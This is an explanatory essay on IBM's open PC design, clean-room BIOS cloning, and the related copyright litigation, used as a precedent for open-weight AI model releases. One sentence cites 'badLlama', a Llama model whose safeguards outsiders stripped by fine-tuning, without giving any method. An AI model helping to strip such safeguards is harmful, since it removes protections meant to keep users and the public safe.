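# IBM's open PC design, the BIOS clones, and what they suggest about open-weight AI models

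## What did IBM publish, and what do open-weight developers publish?

IBM introduced its Personal Computer (IBM PC) in August 1981. The company then had about 40 percent of the world's computer market and was strongest in large machines. It built the PC mostly from other firms' parts and published a manual with the circuit diagrams and the full text of the machine's built-in control program. Other firms soon sold clones, computers that ran the IBM PC's software and took its expansion cards. By the end of the decade, IBM no longer set the standard for PCs.

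An open-weight AI model, such as Meta's Llama, is one whose developer lets anyone download the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model, alter it and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

The IBM PC is a natural precedent to consider for open-weight models. A large company published the workings of an expensive product, gained a great deal from what others built on it, and lost control of the result. How far the resemblance goes depends on what IBM and the open-weight developers each released.

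### The parts of the PC and who owned them

For the processor, the chip that carries out a program's instructions, IBM used Intel's 8088, which Intel would sell to anyone. Most of the important chips around it, such as the timer and the interrupt controller, also came from Intel, according to InformIT's *PC Components, Features, and System Design*, a chapter from a PC hardware handbook.

The bus is the set of wires that connects the processor to the slots for expansion cards, which add memory or connect a printer, for example. The PC had five slots with 62 contacts each. IBM's engineers laid out this bus and the board it ran across, but a circuit that joins off-the-shelf chips contains little that is new enough to patent. A rival could buy the same chips and design a similar board that accepted the same cards.

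Accounts differ on where the bus came from. The economist Langlois, in *Memes and Myths of Antitrust*, traces it to machines hobbyists were already using. OS/2 Museum's *The IBM PC, 41 Years Ago* compares the PC's connector diagram with one from a December 1980 service manual for the Datamaster, an earlier IBM office computer, and finds a strong influence. The diagrams are the better evidence for the wiring, but the idea of leaving slots open for other makers' cards seems to owe more to the hobbyists.

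IBM sold the PC with an operating system it called PC-DOS, which managed files and loaded programs. The system belonged to Microsoft, which at the time supplied the programming language BASIC to most personal computer makers. Microsoft's BASIC was also stored in the PC's permanent memory.

That leaves the BIOS (Basic Input/Output System), the small program in permanent memory that starts the machine and gives other software standard ways to use the screen, keyboard and disks. IBM wrote it, and copyright covered it. It took up 8 kilobytes, a quarter of the space BASIC filled in the same set of chips.

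Programs use the BIOS by making numbered requests, called interrupts. To find out how much memory the machine has, for example, a program issues interrupt 12 (in base 16). The processor looks up that number in a table at the start of memory, runs the BIOS routine at the address listed there, and returns to the program with the answer in a register, a small storage cell inside the processor. Other numbers serve the screen, the disk drive, the keyboard and the printer. IBM explained in the machine's manual, the *Technical Reference* (1981), that this design would let it add new devices later without breaking old programs, because those programs dealt only with the BIOS.

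This arrangement also helped imitators, since the program works with any code that handles interrupt 12 in the same way. A rival needed only a BIOS that returned the same results as IBM's. Some popular programs bypassed the BIOS and controlled the hardware directly, so a clone maker also had to match the hardware closely. The BIOS was the only part of a clone that a rival could neither buy nor freely copy.

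### Why IBM bought the parts in

IBM normally preferred to use its own components, sales force and service contracts, which had hurt its attempts at small machines. The single-user 5100 started at $9,000. The Datamaster, begun in 1978, was still unfinished two years later because management kept changing it to fit other IBM products. *The IBM PC, Part 1*, a recent history of the launch, describes an internal study which found that the parts alone for a personal computer, ordered through IBM's usual channels, would cost more than IBM hoped to charge for the finished machine.

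In July 1980 William Lowe, an executive at IBM's office in Boca Raton, Florida, told the corporate management committee that IBM's culture made it impossible for the company to build a personal computer, and that it should sell another company's under its own name. He may have said this to get a free hand, which he got. Frank Cary, the chief executive, gave him a separate unit that reported directly to Cary, a month to come back with a proposal, and a year to deliver a machine.

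Lowe soon left for a bigger job, and Don Estridge took over. Estridge had bought an Apple II in 1977 and spent evenings tinkering with it, which was unusual among IBM managers. The unit was independent enough that Estridge later told *Business Week* that "IBM acted as a venture capitalist" (quoted in Langlois).

The schedule explains much of the parts list. Disk drives came from Tandon, power supplies from Zenith and printers from Epson. IBM's own factories could bid for the work, but Estridge gave them no preference. The engineers chose Intel partly because they knew its chips from the Datamaster. David Bradley, who had written device-control code for that machine before joining the PC project, recalled in *The Creation of the IBM PC* (1990) that it drove many of the design choices. Intel's 8088 also saved money. It handles sixteen bits at a time internally but exchanges data with the rest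 of the machine eight bits at a time, so the team could use cheaper and more common eight-bit chips around it.

IBM got the PC's operating system from Microsoft. In August 1980 Jack Sams, who was in charge of finding software for IBM's PC, visited Microsoft and asked about CP/M, a widely used operating system. Microsoft did not own CP/M and sent him to Digital Research, which did. Those talks went badly. Microsoft then offered 86-DOS, which a programmer at Seattle Computer Products had written as a near-perfect imitation of CP/M for Intel's newer processors. In July 1981 Microsoft bought all the rights to 86-DOS for $50,000 and a licence back to the seller. IBM paid Microsoft a flat fee and did not secure exclusive rights, so Microsoft could license the same system to any other computer maker as MS-DOS.

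The PC itself shipped with an operating system, PC-DOS, that copied the interface of Digital Research's CP/M. Digital Research threatened to sue, and IBM settled by agreeing to offer CP/M as well. The PC version of CP/M came out months late and cost six times as much as PC-DOS.

InformIT, writing with hindsight, ranks the non-exclusive licence as perhaps the most costly business mistake in history. Langlois argues that IBM saw no harm in leaving Microsoft free to license to others, because hardly anyone in 1980 expected a hobbyists' technology to become a major industry, let alone the future of computing. IBM's sales planning fits this reading. Estridge's team correctly forecast sales of a million machines in three years, but corporate planners did not believe the figure and cut it to 200,000.

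### The Technical Reference manual

IBM sold the *Technical Reference* through its dealers. In the preface, IBM addressed programmers, hardware engineers and "interested persons who have a need to know" how the machine worked. The manual covers the hardware part by part, then the BIOS and how to call it, and ends with appendices that include logic diagrams of the circuits.

IBM published the level of detail someone would need to build a product. For the expansion slots, it listed every contact, the signal each one carries, and the timing rules. For example, a slow card can make the processor wait by pulling one particular line low, but must not hold it low for longer than ten clock cycles, about two millionths of a second. IBM also offered an adapter for joysticks and stated that it made no joysticks, so other companies would have to supply them.

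Appendix A contains the full BIOS listing, about 80 pages and more than 5,800 numbered lines, with the machine code on the left, the human-readable instructions beside it and the programmers' comments on the right. The listing leaves out Microsoft's BASIC, and the manual gives only the address where BASIC begins. The full listing was useful because programmers who call a BIOS routine need to know which registers it will change, and IBM referred them to the notes at the head of each routine for the exact answer.

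IBM wanted outsiders to have all this because it had a year to produce a machine and no time to make everything people might attach to it or run on it. According to *The IBM PC, Part 1*, the team followed Apple's example and published the specifications to get an ecosystem going as fast as possible. The practice was older than Apple. *Disintermediation* (Langlois, 2021) describes how the Altair, a hobbyist kit of 1975, shipped as little more than a box with lights and switches. Its maker could barely keep up with orders, so small firms and hobbyists made the remaining parts, which plugged into its open slots. The Apple II had eight slots and also attracted a group of outside suppliers.

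The Altair's open design also soon led to a clone, the IMSAI 8080. When members of the Homebrew Computer Club in California counted their machines in January 1977, they had 43 IMSAIs and 33 Altairs. One club's survey is weak evidence about a whole market, but it shows that the risk of clones overtaking the original was visible four years before IBM published anything.

In the short run IBM got what it wanted. Martin Alpert, who ran a small technology company in Cleveland, switched his whole business to PC add-ons when he heard the machine was coming. In the spring of 1983 a *New York Times* reporter wrote that "an entire subindustry has sprung up" around the PC.

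IBM published the BIOS listing but kept the copyright, so anyone could read the code but nobody could lawfully reproduce it. The manual carries a copyright notice, and the first bytes of the BIOS spell out a part number and "COPR. IBM 1981". IBM's *PS/2 Model 25 Technical Reference* (1987), for a later machine, states that publishing the information conveyed no rights under IBM's patents or copyrights. Rivals later worked around the copyright with clean-room design, in which one team describes what a program does and a second team, which has never seen the original, writes new code from the description.

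### What a developer releases with open weights

A large language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them in a fixed order. The general plan of that program is called the model's architecture. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights repeatedly until the model predicts the next piece of text well in an enormous collection of writing.

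Running the finished model is called inference. Software turns the user's text into numbers and passes them through the model's layers, multiplying and adding with the weights at each layer. The result is a probability for every possible next piece of text. The software picks one of these pieces, adds it to the text and repeats. Inference doesn't need the training data or the developer's help, so the weights, the architecture and suitable hardware are enough to run the model.

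Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data to change how it behaves. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives the example of training a general model on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics so that it writes in his style. The paper also mentions "badLlama", a version of Meta's model from which outsiders had removed the safeguards by fine-tuning.

With a hosted model, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls or authorises. Users send their text over the internet, typically through an API, which lets one program make requests of another. The developer can turn users away, watch for misuse, and change or withdraw the model. It can also offer fine-tuning, as OpenAI did when it let customers fine-tune its hosted models on OpenAI's servers, under rules about what the training material could contain.

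People often call any model they can download "open source", usually wrongly. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, treats openness as a spectrum that depends on which components a developer releases and under what licence. It reserves "fully open" for releases that also include the training data and the training process. Most releases at the frontier, the highest level of capability at a given time, do not include both. Nobel and colleagues objected to calling Llama 3.2 open source because Meta did not release the training data, and because its licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users and prohibited a list of uses.

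They also count the architecture among the things Meta kept back. Meta cannot have withheld it in the ordinary sense, since nobody could run Llama without it. Their more convincing point is that an outsider cannot switch to a different architecture and keep the weights, because the weights only work in the architecture they were trained in.

| | IBM, for the 1981 PC | A typical open-weight developer |
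|---|---|---|
| Published | Circuit diagrams, signal timings, the BIOS listing with comments | Weights, the architecture and the code to run the model |
| Withheld | Permission to copy the BIOS | Training data and training code; sometimes permission for certain users or uses |
| Never owned | Intel's chips, Microsoft's DOS and BASIC, the bought-in drives | The basic transformer design, much of the text in the training data, the chips that run the model |

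Individual developers differ. Google, for one, designs its own AI chips, and its researchers devised the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

The items in the "published" row differ in kind. A competent programmer could read IBM's BIOS listing and learn why each instruction was there, but could not legally put the code in a rival machine. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run them at once, but nobody can read them the way a programmer reads source code. In that respect, weights are more like the finished contents of the BIOS chip than the listing in Appendix A.

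### Granting access and giving up control

A platform is a product that other firms build their own products on. In *Open Platform Strategies and Innovation* (2010), the economist Kevin Boudreau distinguished two ways an owner can open one. The owner can grant access, which lets others build things that work with the platform, or give up control, which lets others supply or change the platform itself.

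Boudreau studied 21 handheld computing systems between 1990 and 2004. Where owners granted outside hardware firms more access, new devices appeared up to five times as fast. Where owners also gave up some control, the further gain was about a tenth as large. The study covered only handhelds and counted new models, not profits or harms, so its figures do not transfer directly to PCs or AI. They do suggest that an owner can get most of the outside invention it wants by granting access without giving up control.

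IBM meant the slots, the timing rules and the joystick adapter with no joysticks to let others add to a machine that only IBM would make. But it had bought or left unprotected nearly everything in the box except the BIOS, so its control of the platform depended on those 8 kilobytes of copyrighted code and on its name. Once rivals had their own BIOS, the access IBM had given card makers and programmers helped the clones just as much.

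IBM had in mind something close to a hosted model with an API, which others build on but only one company supplies. A developer that releases weights gives others access to a model and knowingly gives up control of it. Z.AI put its name to a document in which Tse and colleagues state that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse a release, and can no longer see how people use the model afterward. The developer still has the means to make the next model. Nobel and colleagues argue that no outsider, however brilliant, could have built Llama 3 from the weights of Llama 2 without the training data.

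AI companies usually cite Linux, the free operating system that runs most of the world's web servers, as the precedent for open models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that open models will overtake closed ones as Linux overtook the proprietary versions of Unix. Nobel and colleagues partly agree, since outsiders do find flaws in open models and build products on them, but they object that Linux grew through contributions. Intel and AMD, for instance, regularly submit improvements to the code that supports their chips, and the project merges them into the shared version. Outsiders have no comparable way to improve Llama's original weights.

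On this point the IBM PC is a closer match for open-weight models than Linux is. One company designed the PC in private, on its own schedule, and then published the result for others to build on. The PC is also an example of unintended copying, whereas the developers of Linux meant from early on for others to copy and change it. IBM had a commercial plan for openness, sound reasons for each decision and a copyright on the part it thought mattered, but it still misjudged how much it was giving away.

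## How did rivals copy the BIOS legally?

By 1982 the BIOS was the only obstacle to a rival firm building an IBM-compatible computer. Some firms copied IBM's BIOS and had to stop, while others wrote their own, following a procedure meant to prove that they had not copied it.

### Why the BIOS had to match so closely

Several companies tried to sell machines that ran MS-DOS but had a different underlying design from IBM's PC. Haigh (2009), in *Opening the Beige Box*, names DEC and Apricot among them and records that these machines failed. They could run programs that relied only on MS-DOS, but many programs also called the BIOS or controlled the hardware directly.

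The spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 and Microsoft Flight Simulator became the usual tests of a clone. Haigh explains that both got their speed from hardware features IBM had not documented, so only a very close copy of the PC could run them.

In Internet History Podcast's *An Interview With Compaq Co-Founder and CEO Rod Canion*, Canion gave the commercial reason for full compatibility. If a clone failed to run even some of the PC's programs, buyers had no reason to trust it to run future ones. Canion was shocked that competitors had stopped short of full compatibility, and guessed that they had rushed to market.

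### One BIOS call, written twice

A rival had to reproduce calls such as the one that prints a character. To make this call, a program puts the number 14 in one register to choose the service and the character's code in another, then issues interrupt 10 (in base 16). In graphics modes, a third register holds the colour.

The BIOS then draws the character at the cursor and moves the cursor one place to the right. At the end of a line, the cursor goes to the start of the next, and at the bottom of the screen everything scrolls up one line. Four codes draw nothing. Backspace moves the cursor left, carriage return moves it to the start of the line, line feed moves it down a line, and the bell code makes the speaker beep.

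That description contains none of IBM's code, and a programmer could satisfy it in many ways. On a screen of 25 lines with 80 characters each, one programmer might store the cursor's row and column as two numbers, counting from 0. Another might number the screen's 2,000 positions from 0 to 1,999 and store the cursor's position as one number, *p*.

| What happens | Version with a row and a column | Version with one position, *p* |
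|---|---|---|
| Ordinary character | Add 1 to the column; if it reaches 80, set it to 0 and add 1 to the row | Add 1 to *p* |
| Carriage return | Set the column to 0 | Divide *p* by 80 and subtract the remainder from *p* |
| Line feed | Add 1 to the row | Add 80 to *p* |
| Backspace | Subtract 1 from the column, unless it is 0 | Subtract 1 from *p*, unless *p* is a multiple of 80 |
| Cursor passes the bottom | If the row reaches 25, scroll and set it to 24 | If *p* reaches 2,000 or more, scroll and subtract 80 |

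Suppose a program prints a letter in the last column of the fifth line. The first version moves the cursor from row 4, column 79 to row 5, column 0. The second changes *p* from 399 to 400, which is the same place because 5 × 80 = 400. The user sees no difference, although the two routines share almost no instructions.

IBM's BIOS kept the cursor's row and column in two bytes at a fixed address in memory, and a program could read those bytes without calling the BIOS. To work with such programs, the second version has to convert *p* back into a row and a column after every character and store them where IBM did. A rival who reproduced only the official inputs and effects of each call would have missed this, and programs that relied on those bytes would have failed with no obvious cause.

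Columbia Data Products, a small computer maker in Maryland, ran into this kind of problem when it built an early clone. Its engineers had to be very careful about how their BIOS set up memory and the interrupt table, and they tested it by trial and error with many other firms' programs and cards.

### The clean-room procedure

Copyright covers the text of a program but not what the program does, so either version of the printing routine is lawful if its programmer wrote it independently. Proving independence is hard because two routines that do the same job often look alike.

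Copying does not have to be deliberate to infringe copyright. *New Software from Old*, part of Lee Hollaar's legal treatise on Digital Law Online, gives the example of George Harrison, who wrote "My Sweet Lord" years after hearing "He's So Fine". A court found that Harrison had infringed the older song's copyright, even if he had copied it unconsciously. IBM had sold its BIOS listing to anyone who wanted it, so a programmer who knew the PC well had quite possibly read the code.

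A clean room divides the work between people who may see the original program and people who may not. The first group, often called the dirty team, studies the original. IBM had published the BIOS listing, so they could read it. If a program's owner hasn't published the code, the team can run tests on the program or disassemble it, which means turning the machine code back into instructions a person can follow.

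The dirty team then writes a specification that must list, for each BIOS call, the inputs, the results, the registers that may change, and any memory locations that other programs read. It must leave out IBM's instructions and comments, as well as IBM's way of organising a routine unless the function leaves no other choice. According to Digital Law Online, a lawyer usually checks the document for anything that belongs to the original's text before the team passes it on.

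The second group, the clean team, writes new code from the specification alone. Its members must never have seen the original code, and preferably know nothing about the original program beyond what is in the specification. Compaq's lawyers advised Canion that anyone who had even glanced at IBM's code could taint the whole project. Phoenix Technologies, which developed a BIOS to sell to other firms, made a point of telling the press that its programmer had previously worked on a Texas Instruments processor and had no experience with Intel's.

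Programmers who have never seen the original code can still end up copying its text if a careless specification or a helpful answer to a later question includes it. The encyclopedia article quoted in History of Information's *Phoenix Technologies Produces the First Commercially Available IBM PC Compatible ROM Bios* therefore goes a little too far in concluding that nothing Phoenix's programmers wrote could have been copied, however closely it matched IBM's code.

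For this reason many clean rooms also have a monitor, who checks what passes between the teams. IPWatchdog's *Preventing an IP Infection* (2023) has the monitor and both teams sign agreements to follow a written procedure. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on the Use of Clean Rooms* (2025) suggests recording who was on each team, sending the monitor a copy of every message about the project that goes into the clean room, and having the people who saw the protected material sign statements that they passed none of it on. Its guidance concerns trade secrets, and the BIOS listing was not secret because IBM sold it through its dealers, but the precautions are the same. Canion does not describe Compaq's paperwork.

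The records matter because the clean-room procedure is largely a way of preparing evidence. The blog history *Send in the Clones* quotes the lawyer David Grais, who said on the television programme *Computer Chronicles* that a firm would be "pretty safe" if it could persuade a judge that the second programmer had not copied. The law does not require a clean room, and a firm can prove independent work by other means.

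Rewriting the original a piece at a time is much riskier. Hollaar compares it to translating a novel gradually. None of the author's words remain at the end, but the result is still a translation of that novel. Each half-rewritten version contains part of the original, and the finished program may keep the original's structure. In 2002, Hollaar knew of no court decision on whether such a program is still derived from the original, but he thought only something as drastic as a clean room would prevent that.

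### Columbia, Compaq, Eagle, Corona and Phoenix

Columbia showed its clone in June 1982, ten months after IBM launched the PC. The Computer History Museum's exhibition page *Send in the Clones*, which shares its title with the blog history, calls it the first IBM PC clone and says a clean room kept Columbia out of a copyright suit. Columbia stopped making computers in 1985.

Canion and two colleagues from Texas Instruments founded Compaq in February 1982 to make a portable computer. The portables on sale had little software, because hundreds of companies were making computers and each company's machines ran different programs. Canion says he had the idea on 8 January 1982 to build a portable that ran the programs people were already writing for IBM's machine.

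In Canion's account, two people produced the BIOS. One read IBM's listing and wrote a specification of what each part did. A colleague who had never seen IBM's code then wrote a new program from that specification. The work took nine months. Compaq announced the machine in November 1982 and shipped it early in 1983. The BIOS is usually said to have cost about $1 million, but Canion gives no figure in the published interview.

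The blog history *Send in the Clones* gives a different account, in which Compaq hired fifteen programmers and barred anyone who knew IBM's BIOS. The team did not trust IBM's published documentation. It examined every BIOS call made by the thirty biggest applications on the market and found by trial and error what answer the program needed to each one. Lotus 1-2-3 and Flight Simulator gave the most trouble.

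In both accounts, the people who wrote Compaq's code were kept away from IBM's, but the accounts differ on whether anyone at Compaq worked from the listing. Canion's version deserves more weight because he received the legal advice and ran the company, although he was speaking some thirty years later and had not written the BIOS himself. The second version is also harder to fit with the dates, because Lotus 1-2-3 went on sale in January 1983 and Compaq could have used it only late in the work or in an early copy. Both accounts may be partly right. One person could have written the specification from the listing, and a larger team could then have used real programs to find what the specification had missed.

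J. Steven Flannigan, who led the BIOS work at Compaq, thought the job suited older engineers. He said a 20-year-old would not be able to resist "'improving' on IBM". An improvement was a fault in a clone if a program relied on the IBM BIOS's original behaviour.

IBM accused Eagle Computer and Corona of copying its BIOS. The Computer History Museum says IBM sued Eagle "swiftly", but Eagle's clone came out within a year of the PC, and other accounts date the dispute to early 1984. Once IBM acted, the disputes ended quickly, and by the end of February 1984 the trade press was reporting that IBM had won both. Eagle settled, halted production and developed its own BIOS. Canion remembers the firms that copied from the manual being "sued and shut down", but Eagle was able to continue with new code.

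IBM kept up this policy for years. It settled with the Japanese electronics company Matsushita in 1987, and in 1993 it sued another, Kyocera, over computers from the second half of the 1980s.

Phoenix did more than any computer maker to undo the protection IBM had counted on. In the spring of 1984 it offered a clean-room BIOS that any manufacturer could license, and a competitor, Award Software, announced a similar product at almost the same time. A new clone maker could now order a BIOS along with its other parts, instead of needing lawyers and two teams of programmers to develop its own.

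IBM came out ahead in the recorded BIOS disputes, but within three years of the PC's launch its copyright no longer kept anyone out of the market. With open-weight models, rivals start roughly where clone makers were in 1984, because a working copy is available from the first day.

No court record or participant's account supports the claim, sometimes made in popular histories, that IBM took Compaq or Phoenix to court over the BIOS and lost, though IBM may have made threats in private. Canion says that IBM's outright copiers were sued, but does not say that Compaq was. *NEC v. Intel*, decided in 1989, also seems to have been the first American trial in which a court accepted clean-room evidence. It would not have been the first if Compaq or Phoenix had already beaten IBM with that argument.

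### How the courts separated function from text

When Columbia and Compaq started work, it was unclear whether copyright covered a program stored in a chip. A federal court in Illinois had ruled in 1979 that it did not, but one in California had ruled in 1981 that it did, in a case over an input-output routine in permanent memory, a program much like a BIOS.

A case about the Apple II settled the matter for most people. Franklin Computer sold a compatible machine called the Ace and admitted copying fourteen of Apple's programs, some of them from permanent memory. The copies still contained the word "Applesoft" and the name of James Huston, an Apple programmer who had hidden it in the code. Apple estimated that the fourteen programs had taken 46 person-months and more than $740,000 to write.

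Franklin argued that copyright did not protect programs of this type, because they were part of the machine or a method of operating it. In July 1982, a federal district judge was unsure enough about this to refuse Apple a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped Franklin from selling its copies until the trial. Compaq was working on its BIOS at the time, and its lawyers were insisting on precautions even though the judge had just declined to stop a firm that admitted outright copying.

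On 30 August 1983, when the Compaq portable was already on sale, an appeals court reversed that decision. In *Apple Computer, Inc. v. Franklin Computer Corporation*, Judge Sloviter (1983) wrote that copyright covers a program whether it is in human-readable or machine form, whether it is on paper or in a chip, and whether it runs the computer or does a task for the user.

Sloviter also had to address the rule that copyright does not protect ideas or methods. The Supreme Court had set this rule in *Baker v. Selden* (1879), a dispute over a book that explained a bookkeeping system. The copyright covered the book, but others could use the system and print the blank forms it needed. Congress later wrote the rule into the Copyright Act.

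Sloviter applied the rule to software by asking whether someone could write a different program that performed the same function. If so, copyright protected Apple's program as one expression of an idea. If there was practically only one way to write it, the idea and the expression had merged, and copyright would not protect the program.

IBM's BIOS code qualified for copyright protection because other firms could write different code to do the same job. IBM therefore had a claim against firms that copied its code, but not against those that wrote their own.

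Franklin also had a practical excuse. Its head of engineering testified that he had spent 30 to 40 hours studying one of Apple's programs and had decided that Franklin could not rewrite it, because it had too many "entry points" for its size. Programs for the Apple II jumped to particular addresses inside Apple's code, so a replacement had to have the right instructions at those addresses. Sloviter called full compatibility "a commercial and competitive objective" that had no bearing on the legal question.

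Clones of the PC did better than clones of the Apple II partly because most PC programs reached the BIOS through a table of interrupts. A rival could put its own routines anywhere in memory and enter their addresses in the table. Franklin later made Apple II clones with its own code, but they were noticeably less compatible, and the company left the business within a few years.

Apple's case against Franklin never went to trial, though some accounts, including the blog history, say Franklin won a trial and then lost on appeal. The district judge held a three-day hearing on the injunction, and the appeals court sent the case back for him to reconsider. Franklin settled in January 1984 and agreed to stop using Apple's code. IBM succeeded against Eagle and Corona a few weeks later.

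*NEC v. Intel* raised the same questions about code inside the processor. Intel's 8086 and 8088 carried out each instruction as a series of smaller steps, which Intel had written as a program called microcode and stored on the chip. The Japanese company NEC sold processors that ran the same instructions, and Intel accused it of copying the microcode. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that the first judge heard most of the case but then had to withdraw because he owned $80 of Intel stock through an investment club.

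His successor, Judge Gray, had no background in electronics and took a two-day course in it before the trial. In *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp* (1989), Gray held that microcode is a computer program and that copyright can protect it. He disagreed slightly with Sloviter about procedure. He thought a court should consider how many ways there are to write something when it compares the two programs, not when it decides whether the first one qualifies for copyright.

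NEC won its copyright case against Intel by comparing Intel's microcode with a clean-room version. It had not used a strict clean room to develop its own chips, but for the trial it had an engineer write microcode for the same hardware without seeing either company's version. Tech Monitor reported that NEC found the new code very similar to Intel's, while Intel found significant differences. The judge took the similarities as a sign that the task dictated parts of the code, so the resemblance between NEC's code and Intel's did not prove copying. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Intel Loses NEC Trial but Claims Anti-Piracy Victory* that Intel had also forfeited its copyright, because companies making its chips under licence had left off the copyright notice.

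According to Canion, Compaq's dirty team could read IBM's code in a printed manual. Most companies do not publish their code, and an outsider who disassembles a program has to copy it in the process. In *Sega v. Accolade*, Accolade had disassembled Sega's game cartridges to learn how to make its own games work on Sega's console, and the court had to decide whether the copying involved was itself an infringement.

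According to Microprocessor Report, the first judge ruled against Accolade and remarked that it could have worked in a clean room. That suggestion didn't help much, because a clean room also needs someone to find out what the original does. In 1992 an appeals court reversed the ruling. It held that disassembly is fair use, a lawful exception to copyright, when it is the only way to reach the ideas and functions that copyright does not protect and the person has a legitimate reason to look for them.

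*Sony v. Connectix* (2000) extended this to a BIOS. Connectix sold a program that let an ordinary computer play games made for Sony's PlayStation. It tried to separate its teams, failed, and had its engineers disassemble Sony's BIOS directly. The finished product contained none of Sony's code. The same appeals court held that the copies Connectix made during development were fair use, and that a BIOS gets weaker copyright protection than a more literary work because nobody can examine its unprotected parts without copying it. Sony later bought the product and took it off the market.

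In those two cases the finished products used the other company's interface but none of its program code, apart from a few bytes that Sega's console required. Google went further and copied about 11,500 lines of code from Java, a programming platform that Oracle owned, for its Android phone system. These lines named Java's ready-made routines and specified what a programmer had to supply to each one, much as IBM's interrupt and register numbers did for the BIOS. Google wrote its own code for the routines. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021) the Supreme Court held that the copying was fair use. The Court assumed for the sake of argument that copyright covered such lines, so that question is still open.

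A company that did today what Compaq did in 1982 would have a stronger legal case. It would also need such strict separation less, at least under American law, though a clean room is still the easiest way to convince a judge.

### Why a clean room does not help against patents

A patent gives its owner rights over an invention, even against someone who arrives at it independently. A company can therefore lose a patent case even if it proves that its engineers never saw the original.

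In 1981 IBM could not have been sure of getting a patent on what the BIOS did. In 1983 Sloviter wrote that a program's method would be protected, "if at all", by patent law, and described the question as still unresolved. Copyright was more dependable, but it left rivals free to write their own code that did the same thing.

Intel later had both copyright and patent protection. Chips and Technologies, a California company, announced processors compatible with Intel's 386 that used none of Intel's microcode. Slater (1992), in *Intel Sues C&T*, reports that Intel made no copyright claim. It filed two patent suits on 28 February 1992, one over the processors and one over a companion chip for arithmetic. Intel could not bring such suits against AMD, which also made 386-compatible chips, because the two companies had licensed their patents to each other. NEC also held a licence to Intel's patents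 when it won its case over microcode.

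## How did IBM lose the PC standard?

Once Phoenix was selling a legal BIOS to any manufacturer, IBM could no longer keep clones off the market. IBM still outsold every clone maker, and the clone makers waited to see its next model before designing their own. Over the next four years IBM lost that lead, and its attempt to regain control with a patented design failed.

### What the market shares count

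In 1983 IBM sold 670,000 PCs for $2.7 billion, or about $4,000 each, while Apple sold 640,000 machines. Langlois, who gives these figures, puts IBM's share of the market that year at 26 percent. In 1984 the PC division's revenue passed $4 billion. As a separate company, the division would have been the third-largest computer firm in the world, according to Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson (2012), in *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope*.

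IBM's share of the personal computer market fell from 41 percent in 1985 to 30 percent in 1987, according to figures from the research firm Dataquest reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Alliance of 60 Firms Announces Plans to Develop New System* (1988). According to Langlois, IBM made fewer than half of the IBM-compatible computers sold in 1986.

These percentages are not directly comparable, because some are shares of all personal computers and others are shares of only the IBM-compatible ones. If 60 of every 100 personal computers sold are IBM-compatible and IBM made 27 of those 60, IBM has 27 percent of the whole market and 45 percent of the compatible market.

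Estimates of the whole market also differ in what they include. If Langlois's 26 percent is a share of units, the market in 1983 was about 2.6 million machines (670,000 divided by 0.26). That is probably too few to include the cheap home computers that Commodore and others were selling by the million. Dataquest's two figures are the best evidence of IBM's decline, since they come from one firm that presumably counted the same way both times.

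IBM's managers could easily have missed the decline, because in a growing market IBM could lose share without losing revenue. Bresnahan and colleagues found no sign of trouble in its PC revenue for 1985 or 1986. By 1994 IBM was no longer the largest seller of personal computers, according to Haigh's history in Communications of the ACM. In 2005 it sold its PC business to Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker.

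### Why each clone helped the standard more than IBM

Software companies prefer to write for the machine with the most users. A program written for the IBM PC also ran on a Compaq, so each clone sold added a potential customer for IBM-compatible software. This encouraged companies to write more programs for the IBM standard, which in turn made compatible machines more attractive to the public. But the programs didn't give buyers a reason to choose IBM's machine over a cheaper one that ran them equally well.

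The clone makers also benefited from nearly everything that had grown up around the PC, including expansion cards, programming tools, shops and magazines. IBM's success had attracted this investment, and the clone makers didn't have to pay for it.

Microsoft was in a better position because almost every clone needed its operating system. In the example above, IBM earns money on 27 machines, and Microsoft can charge the clone makers for the other 33. Intel also gained because the clones used its processors or compatible ones.

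According to Bresnahan and colleagues, IBM had two ways to make its early success last. It could remain the leading maker of PCs and earn good profits despite some competition from clones, as Intel later did in processors. Or it could gain enough control over the standard to dictate terms to the rest of the industry, as Microsoft later did with Windows. IBM lost its technical lead in 1986 and tried to take control of the standard in 1987.

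### Compaq reaches the 386 first

IBM's 1984 PC/AT used Intel's 80286, a faster successor to the 8088, and the clone makers followed with their own 80286 machines. Until then, a compatible computer was one that matched a model IBM already sold.

Intel's next processor, the 80386, could work on 32 bits at a time, twice as many as the 80286. Compaq put it in the Deskpro 386 in 1986. IBM had no 386 machine until the following year, so the Deskpro had no IBM model to match. Compaq called the Deskpro compatible because it ran the programs and took the cards that PC owners already had.

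Compaq could build the Deskpro 386 without IBM's permission or technical help. Intel sold Compaq the 386 processor, as it had sold IBM the 8088, and had designed the new chip to run programs written for its earlier processors. With the Deskpro, buyers saw that they could get the next generation of PC without waiting for IBM.

### The PS/2 and the Micro Channel bus

IBM introduced the Personal System/2, or PS/2, in April 1987. The more powerful models had a new bus, the Micro Channel, which IBM promoted as the main improvement over its older machines because it could move data faster. IBM held patents on several aspects of the bus, so other companies had to pay for a licence to build Micro Channel computers.

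Many people expected the clone makers to pay. Haigh quotes an analyst at the research firm Gartner who thought they would have to match IBM's new design to keep their corporate customers. IBM also tried to force the change by withdrawing the PC/AT, its best-selling model, from the American market. According to Bresnahan and colleagues, IBM's European branch kept selling the AT successfully.

The Micro Channel's problem was that it did not accept existing expansion cards. Langlois attributes the problem to older software, but Bresnahan and colleagues attribute it to the cards, as do contemporary reports. A company with hundreds of PCs might have bought memory, network and other cards for most of them, none of which would fit the new slots. A marketing manager at Hewlett-Packard told the Los Angeles Times that customers were worried about giving up "that large investment".

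Buyers got little in return. Thomas Yuen of AST Research, a clone maker, said the new bus, the Micro Channel, had shown no advantage over the old one. Yuen was a competitor, but Bresnahan and colleagues, who had no stake in the matter, reach a similar conclusion. In their account, the managers who most wanted the Micro Channel worked in IBM's large-systems division. They wanted it because it would help PCs draw data from mainframes, the big central computers that were IBM's main business, but few PC buyers needed to do that yet.

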